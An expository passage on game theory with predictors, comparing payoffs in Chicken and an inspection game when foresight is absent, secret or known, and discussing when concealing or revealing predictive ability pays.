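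The predictor could try to win Chicken with an announcement alone, by telling the other driver, "You will swerve." If she believes this, she expects the predictor to go straight, so she swerves and the forecast comes true. "You will go straight" would also be self-fulfilling, and the predictor would like to choose between the two. But if she knows that the predictor will still foresee her actual move, she has no reason to believe "You will swerve." She can go straight and rely on the predictor to swerve. The announcement works only if something else prevents the predictor from responding to what it foresees.

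The second remedy is to avoid foreseeing the other driver's move. If neither driver can foresee the other's move and nothing else distinguishes them, the standard solution, again treating the ranks as amounts, is for each to go straight half the time. Each then averages 2.5, better than the 2 that a known predictor gets, but they crash in a quarter of races. If a crash is worth −100, each goes straight only once in 103 races. They then average about 2.99 and crash about once in 10,600 races.

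It is hard to convince the opponent that the predictor won't look. If she thinks it is looking when it isn't, she will go straight, and it may not see her in time. A promise not to look isn't very convincing, because once the race has started, the predictor has nothing to lose by looking and could save its life. It would do better to smash its crystal ball in front of her. The chooser in Drescher's problem could likewise give up the computing power it needs to run the predictor's program, provided the predictor finds out.

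Concealing foresight works because the paradox depends on the opponent knowing about it. If she believes that neither driver has foresight, she goes straight half the time. The predictor foresees her choice and gets 2 or 4, averaging 3. The following table compares the three situations for both games, treating the ranks as amounts and assuming perfect foresight.

| | Nobody has foresight | Foresight is secret | Opponent knows about it |
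|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken: predictor | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken: opponent | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Inspection: inspector | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Inspection: factory | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |

In Chicken, secret foresight also helps the predictor's opponent, because the predictor never crashes into her. The inspector, by contrast, should tell the factory manager that she has foresight, and he should be glad to hear it. She may even gain by claiming foresight she doesn't have, at least until he tests her.

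A secret like this is hard to keep in repeated games. A driver with foresight always does the opposite of his opponent, so exactly one of them swerves every time. Without foresight, ten such races in a row would happen only once in 1,024 tries. Scriven's advice to save secret information for when there is a great deal to gain applies here too. Concealment may also require lying, because if the other driver asks whether the predictor can foresee her move, refusing to answer is likely to make her suspicious.

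A predictor therefore has to decide whether to reveal that it can predict, and whether to reveal what it predicts. These decisions are linked because publishing accurate forecasts also reveals the ability to make them. A government that expects to face rivals in disputes like Chicken has a reason to withhold forecasts of their behaviour, even if publishing them would otherwise do no harm. The inspector has a reason to publish a few forecasts that nobody needs, so that managers of factories she never visits will believe she can foresee what they do.
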